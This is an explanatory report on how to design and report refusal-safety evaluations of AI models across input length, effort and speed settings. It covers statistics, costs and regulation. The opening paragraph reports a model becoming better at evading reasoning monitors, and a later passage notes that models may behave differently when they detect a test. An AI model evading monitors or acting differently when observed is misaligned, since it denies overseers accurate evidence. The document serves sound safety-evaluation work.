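According to OpenAI's card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. In most of these tests, OpenAI told the model to misbehave. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break restrictions on its own. Still, the trend toward better evasion has continued, so tests of a lower effort setting should measure both how often the model refuses and how well monitoring works.

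### What the law and official guidance require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model of this size or a "substantially modified" version of one. The report must give basic facts such as the supported languages, intended uses, and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

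The law doesn't prescribe any input length, effort level or speed for tests. Large developers explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so a fast mode with unchanged weights would probably need a new report only if it counted as substantial under the developer's own criteria. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, so many of the failures that refusal tests measure fall outside it.

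The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating configurations. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

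Signatories to the code must give the EU's AI Office a report that describes the versions of a model on the market and how their risks and safeguards differ. They must test the model in ways that bring out what it can do, for example by adjusting the computation it uses to answer, and that match how they expect people to use it. On a natural reading, a developer that sells million-token inputs should run some tests at long lengths, although the code sets no minimum.

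Signatories must also update the report if a change materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include further training, new tools and more computation at the time of use, but not less computation, though that would presumably count if it materially changed the model's behaviour. The code emphasises added capability, as the developers do. The full reports go to the AI Office and the public may see only a summary, so a result missing from a public card is not evidence that a company broke the code.

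Companies that host other developers' open models have fewer duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Quantizing the weights or compressing the cache takes almost no computation. By this criterion, a host could remove many of a model's refusals without taking on the original developer's obligations.

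In the United States, federal guidance on evaluation is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's draft practices for automated benchmark tests, published in January 2026, encourage evaluators to document their settings and limit their claims to what a test supports. Britain also has no law requiring developers to test particular configurations, and AISI relies on companies to give it access.

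AISI's contribution to the Astra card is a good example of how to report test conditions. AISI says it measured abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors and could not complete its tests of how well Astra can be monitored as an agent. It also noticed that the summaries of Astra's reasoning available to API users were sometimes missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyberattacks. An outside evaluator who relies on those summaries could therefore lose most of the evidence in the longest sessions.

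## How to design an evaluation that covers length and speed

Suppose a company is about to release a model with a million-token context window, four effort levels and two speeds. Its existing safety test uses 1,000-token prompts at the default settings of high effort and standard speed. The company wants to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests with longer prompts and at the other settings.

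Current guidance covers much of the general procedure. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) comes from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. It complements a US draft described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network excludes safeguard testing, including automated refusal tests, from its scope, but its advice on settings, samples and judges is still useful here.

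### Eighty cells and a first pass through twenty

The company first lists the factors it will vary:

- input length: 1,000, 10,000, 100,000, 400,000 or 900,000 tokens
- reasoning effort: low, medium, high or max
- speed: standard or fast
- position of the harmful material: in the middle of the input or at the end

Together these make 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 80 combinations, or cells. A pairwise design tests fewer cells but still includes every pair of settings at least once. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols, where four of the eight possible combinations are enough to cover every pair. For a system with 20 controls that have ten settings each, 180 tests can cover every pair, compared with 10²⁰ possible combinations.

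The two factors with the most settings determine the minimum. Five lengths and four effort levels make 20 pairs, and each test can cover only one of them, so no pairwise design can have fewer than 20 cells. This one has exactly 20:

| Input length (tokens) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | standard, middle | fast, end | standard, end | fast, middle |
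| 10,000 | fast, end | standard, end | fast, middle | standard, middle |
| 100,000 | standard, end | fast, middle | standard, middle | fast, end |
| 400,000 | fast, middle | standard, middle | fast, end | standard, end |
| 900,000 | fast, middle | standard, end | fast, end | standard, middle |

Adding a third position, such as the beginning of the input, would raise the total to 120 cells but leave the minimum at 20. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) describes free software that can generate such designs for evaluations with more factors.

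### What the twenty cells miss

The design tests each pair of length and effort at only one speed and in one position. If the model fails only at 100,000 tokens with low effort, fast mode and the harmful passage in the middle, this design will miss the failure. For ordinary software, Kuhn and colleagues cite studies in which pairwise tests could find 50% to 97% of faults. They also describe a medical device that failed only with a particular combination of four settings.

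Results for AI models are less encouraging. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked small vision-language models questions about images and distorted both the image and the wording in 400 combinations. Two Qwen models correctly answered some questions under every individual distortion, but got 26% to 29% of those questions wrong under at least one combination. With 25 tests per question, pairwise designs found only 53% to 57% of the questions with such failures. Testing the strongest distortions first found 65% to 68%, and testing in an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The experiment measured wrong answers, not harmful ones, but it suggests using a pairwise design only as a base and adding combinations that look likely to fail based on earlier evidence.

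Low effort with 900,000 tokens seems the most likely pair of settings to cause problems, because low effort and long inputs together did the most damage to GPT-oss-120b. The 20 cells include this pair only once, in fast mode with the harmful material in the middle. Adding the other three combinations of speed and position brings the plan to 23 cells. No two of the original 20 cells differ only in speed, so if one does badly, the tester cannot tell which setting is responsible. The four cells with low effort and 900,000 tokens differ only in speed and position, so they show the effects of those two settings directly.

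### The inputs for each cell

The company writes 100 harmful aims and prepares three inputs from each, for 300 inputs per cell. All three inputs use the same filler, taken from documents that customers might upload.

| Input | What it contains | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | one passage that states the harmful aim | whether the model still refuses an obvious request |
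| Implied request | several passages that together imply the same aim | whether the model recognizes harm that it has to infer |
| Matched harmless task | a harmless aim from the same field, presented in the same way | whether the model can still do the work at all |

If the model still refuses explicit requests at 900,000 tokens but complies with implied ones, it probably has trouble recognizing the harm. If it complies with both, its refusals themselves have weakened.

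Some controls need to be run in only a few cells. To test a guardrail, the company fills an input with copies of the harmful passage. If the guardrail catches the copies but misses a single passage in an equally long input, the main problem is dilution by the surrounding text, whereas missing both points to trouble with length itself. In the worst cells, the company should also scatter the passages of the implied requests, because keeping them together made GPT-oss-120b look safer than it was. Harmless requests that sound dangerous show whether a model with a higher refusal rate is also refusing customers' legitimate requests.

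A novel with a weapons request in the middle looks like a test, and NAAIMES warns that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a test. Realistic documents reduce this problem but do not remove it. Reports should therefore state how often the model mentioned being tested, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

The network also recommends keeping the prompts used to adjust a test separate from those used for the final result. It suggests starting with two to five items for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. A refusal test has little to tune, so the company can reasonably reserve most of its prompts for the final evaluation.

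### Reading refusals beside task success

The company should sort the answers to harmful requests into refusals, usable harmful answers and useless answers. Suppose the model refuses 95% of harmful requests at 1,000 tokens and 70% at 900,000, while its success rate on matched harmless tasks falls from 90% to 30%. If it succeeds equally often on the harmful requests it doesn't refuse, usable harmful answers rise from 4.5% of harmful requests (0.05 × 0.90) to 9% (0.30 × 0.30).

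The danger has doubled, even though the share of requests the model does not refuse has risen sixfold, from 5% to 30%. The refusal rate alone would therefore overstate the increase. But a successor that refuses just as often and keeps its full ability in long inputs would give usable harmful answers 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% of the time. The company should therefore treat the fall in refusals as a warning about the next model, even if the present one performs too poorly on long inputs to do much harm.

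A rise in refusals can also be misleading. In the padding test of GPT-4.1-nano, refusals rose while the model's ability fell. A real gain in safety would reduce the number of usable harmful answers without affecting performance on harmless tasks.

### Checking the judge and the guardrail at every length

An automated judge can make a model's rate of harmful answers appear to differ between short and long inputs when it is the same. Suppose 10% of the model's answers are harmful at both lengths, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. If the judge catches 95% of harmful answers to short inputs but only 75% of those to long inputs, the reported rates are 11.3% and 9.3%, and the model appears safer on long inputs.

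Where possible, the judge should see only the request and the answer, so that the long document cannot affect its verdict. If the request is only implied, the tester can tell the judge the original aim in a sentence. Long answers and long written reasoning can still cause judging errors. NAAIMES recommends comparing judges with human ratings on a representative sample. The sample should include perhaps 100 answers from each length, and error rates should be reported separately for each. At two or three minutes per answer, 500 ratings take about 20 hours. The network also suggests keyword searches for finding refusals in large sets of transcripts, but these give badly wrong results for some answers from models with a compressed cache, so they need the same check.

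Guardrails need two tests. Running the guardrail alone on inputs of every length shows how much it misses and how often it raises false alarms. Running the whole product shows what a customer would receive. The tester also has to record which model answered, because an older model may handle flagged requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, this fallback is automatic in most Claude applications, but API customers have to set it up themselves. A test through the API may therefore give a different result from the same test in Anthropic's own apps.

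### Pairing the prompts

When the company compares two configurations, it should send the same prompts to both. Suppose the model refuses 285 of 300 harmful requests (95%) at standard speed and 276 (92%) in fast mode, with 12 refused only at standard speed and 3 only in fast mode. Those 15 prompts, called discordant pairs, are the evidence about which speed is safer, because the rest have the same outcome at both speeds.

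McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least this uneven if each change were equally likely to go either way. That equals the chance of getting 3 or fewer heads, or 3 or fewer tails, in 15 coin tosses, which is 3.5%. By the usual 5% standard, fast mode refuses significantly less often. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the two results as separate samples, the probability would be about 14%, and the same data would look inconclusive.

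Pairing can also save money. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared models on public leaderboards and found that a typical unpaired comparison needed 2.15 times as many prompts as a paired one. But the number of prompts needed is easy to miscalculate. A common shortcut is to adjust the output of a calculator made for unpaired samples. With three of the five formulas and calculators Kotawala checked, this gives about half the number needed, such as 515 prompts instead of 1,028 in one example.

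The smallest difference that a paired test can detect 80% of the time is roughly

2.8 × √(share of discordant pairs / number of prompts).

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that the smallest detectable difference depends on how often the two versions disagree as well as on the number of prompts. With 100 explicit requests per cell and disagreement on 15% of them, that difference is about 11 percentage points. The first pass can therefore find failures as large as those in GPT-oss-120b, which lost 29 to 60 points, but not small ones.

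Testing 23 cells can also produce false alarms. If no cell truly differs from the default, 20 independent comparisons with it at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The company can apply a stricter threshold or, better, repeat any significant comparison with new prompts.

Ten versions of one request provide less evidence than ten unrelated requests, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. When Kotawala accounted for the similarity between test questions on the same subject, the number of unresolved differences between neighbouring models on one leaderboard rose from four to six of the nine. Running each prompt several times measures how much the model varies on that prompt but does not replace new prompts. NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs) for such data and reports that they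 often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

A company that wants to reuse its safety results for fast mode needs evidence that the model behaves nearly the same at both speeds. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test will usually miss one even if it exists. In *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a paired comparison of 60 tasks had only about an 8% chance of detecting a true improvement of 5 percentage points. Detecting it 80% of the time would have required 157 tasks.

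Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two speeds produce meaningfully different refusal rates, and the data must show otherwise. The company first chooses a margin, the largest difference it will accept. It then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference in refusal rates and declares the two speeds equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Statisticians call this procedure TOST, short for "two one-sided tests", because it is the same as running one test in each direction at the 5% level.

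For a margin of 3 points and a refusal rate of 95% at both speeds, the number of prompts at each speed is approximately

(1.645 + 1.645)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.03² ≈ 1,140.

One 1.645 sets the 5% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence. The other gives the test 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of passing if results at the two speeds really are the same. With 1,140 prompts, the interval extends about 1.5 points on either side of the measured difference, so the test passes only if that difference is below about 1.5 points.

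| Change to the plan | Prompts per speed |
|---|---|
| Original plan | 1,140 |
| Only a fall in refusals matters | 900 |
| Fast mode really refuses 1 point less often | 2,200 |
| Margin of 1 point instead of 3 | 10,300 |
| Paired prompts, 5% discordant | 600 |
| Paired prompts, 2% discordant | 240 |

The original figure is for independent samples at the two speeds. With pairing, the number of prompts needed falls in proportion to the share of discordant pairs. A lossless fast mode at temperature zero should produce very few of these, so 1,140 is a cautious number there. But if the share is 2%, 240 prompts would contain only about five discordant pairs, and the company should use an exact method instead of this approximation.

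Kadadekar used a margin of 3 points in the study of speculative decoding, and 25 of 27 comparisons passed. The other two had identical rates at the end of the scale, where the usual formula for the interval doesn't work. Kadadekar also required a standardized measure of the difference to stay below a cutoff, but chose that cutoff after seeing the data and acknowledges this weakness. A company can avoid the problem by fixing its margin and prompts in advance.

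The choice of margin also needs a safety argument. A three-point margin would allow refusals to fall from 95% to 92%, which means harmful compliance would rise from 5% to 8%, an increase of more than half. A margin acceptable for rude jokes may be far too wide for weapons instructions. The company should also expect some failures if it tests many cells. With 90% power in each of ten independent comparisons, a truly identical fast mode has only a 35% chance of passing all ten.

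### What zero failures can show

For the most serious requests, the company hopes to see no harmful answers at all. But zero failures in 300 independent trials is compatible with any true failure rate up to about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

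If a model fails on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The upper limit on the failure rate also applies only to requests like those in the test. Attackers look for unusual prompts that work, so a company that has tested 300 ordinary requests knows little about how well its model resists a new jailbreak.

### What the plan costs

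Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, with fast mode at twice the price. The rate per token is the same for inputs of any length up to a million tokens. If the imagined model had these prices and wrote 2,000 tokens per answer, the 23 cells with 300 inputs each would cost about $14,900, and all 80 cells would cost about $42,000. The 900,000-token inputs account for well over half of each total.

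The equivalence test at 900,000 tokens would send 1,140 prompts at each speed. Caching makes the test much cheaper if several requests share a document, because later requests read the stored copy at a small fraction of the normal price. The table assumes 57 documents with 20 requests each and a separate cache for each speed. The figures for GPT-6 Astra use OpenAI's *Pricing* from September 2026.

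| Model | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $12,400 | $1,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $24,900 | $2,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $62,100 | $10,200 |

Anthropic's price list now includes fast mode for Fable 5.2. At maximum effort, answers could easily be ten times as long, which would add about $1,200 to each Opus figure.

These savings depend on the position of the request, because a cache can reuse only the input before the first difference between two prompts. If the request comes at the end, almost everything is reusable. If it is in the middle, the model has to process the second half again each time, which reduces the saving to about half. If it comes first, there is no saving.

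Sharing documents also makes the results less independent. With only ten documents, the Opus test would cost $880, but each document would be used in 114 requests. If the differences between the two speeds had a correlation of just 0.01 within a document, 1,140 prompts would provide only as much information as about 535 independent ones. Using 57 documents would raise that to about 960, which justifies the extra $600.

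Anthropic and OpenAI both halve the price of requests that can wait in a batch, but Anthropic does not offer this discount in fast mode. Batching only the standard-mode requests would save money but could spoil the comparison, because Anthropic may serve batches differently and the test could measure that difference rather than the effect of fast mode.

Limits on fast inference can also make the results unreliable. OpenAI warns that once traffic reaches a million input tokens a minute, increasing it by more than 50% in 15 minutes may cause some fast requests to run at standard speed. Two 900,000-token prompts a minute exceed the million-token threshold. Anthropic returns an error when fast mode runs out of capacity. A poorly written test program might count these errors as refusals, or repeat the request at standard speed without recording the change.

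NAAIMES recommends evaluation frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot, which send the prompts, handle errors and store the results. It also advises starting with a small run. Ten prompts in each of the 23 cells would cost about $500 at the Opus prices and could reveal a broken judge, a truncated document or the wrong speed before the company pays for the rest.

### Is full coverage affordable?

A large developer can afford to test all 80 cells in this example. Even with 1,140 prompts in every cell, the run would cost about $160,000 at the Opus prices without caching. A university group might struggle to pay for the 23-cell plan, and at GPT-6 Astra's September prices, running 300 inputs in all 80 cells would cost the group about $200,000.

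The objection is more convincing when there are more factors. Testing with and without guardrails, with and without tools, and in three languages would raise the total from 80 cells to 960. Long agent sessions cost more than single answers, and people still have to check the judge. No evaluator could then test every cell, although a pairwise design could still need as few as 20. NAAIMES accepts that evaluators have to balance thoroughness against cost, and leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

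A sensible order is to test the default first, then the combinations customers use most, then those that did worst in earlier models. Developers have a large advantage because they can see how customers use their products and know how fast mode works. If a developer can show that its fast mode is lossless, one equivalence test is probably enough, and the money saved can go to testing long inputs at low effort. An outside evaluator without this information should keep speed as a variable in the design.

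Developers can also reduce the number of cells to test by offering fewer configurations. If nobody has tested low effort above 400,000 tokens, the company could block that combination at launch and allow it later. This would annoy some customers, but it costs less than testing the combination and is safer than releasing it untested.

### When to test again

A result stays useful only while the configuration stays the same. These changes should trigger a new test:

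| Change | What to run first |
|---|---|
| New serving software, hardware or decoding method | equivalence test against the old version, on short and long inputs |
| Lower precision in the weights or the cache | flip rate on harmful requests, plus harmless tasks |
| Larger context window | new cells at the added lengths, and the guardrail at those lengths |
| New default effort | harmful and harmless inputs at the new default, at every length |
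| New guardrail or fallback model | guardrail alone, then the whole product |
| New system prompt, chat template or compaction method | the default cell and long agent sessions |
| New weights | the full plan |

Some of these changes are easy to miss. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI renamed its Priority processing "Fast mode" and made it faster for GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who noticed only the new name would not have known to retest. OpenAI also gives its cybersecurity customers model names that always point to the latest suitable model, so the same request may reach different weights next month.

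Customers may not hear about every change, so they can also run a small, fixed set of short prompts every day and look for sudden shifts in the results. Two hundred prompts cost very little but will detect only large changes that affect many requests. They will also miss faults that occur only in long inputs, so running a few long prompts each week is worth the extra expense.

### What the report should state

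ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department, recommends publishing as much as is safe and withholding details that would help an attacker or let developers train on the test. A public report can describe how the tester built a set of jailbreaks without printing them, and the developer can receive the full set privately. Following this advice and that of NAAIMES, a report on length and speed should state:

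- the question, the intended users and the margin fixed in advance
- the exact model version, the provider, the access route and the test dates
- the measured input lengths, the type of filler and the position of the harmful material
- the effort setting and the number of reasoning tokens the model actually used
- the speed requested and the speed served
- the numerical precision, cache format and decoding method, or a note that the provider did not disclose them
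- the system prompt, the sampling settings and the tools available
- which guardrails were on and which model produced each answer
- the number of independent requests, documents and repeated runs
- separate counts of refusals, harmful answers, unusable answers and technical errors
- success on the matched harmless tasks
- the judge's version and instructions, with its error rate at each length
- confidence intervals and the number of discordant pairs
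- the configurations on sale that the test did not cover
- any financial or other ties between the evaluator and the developer
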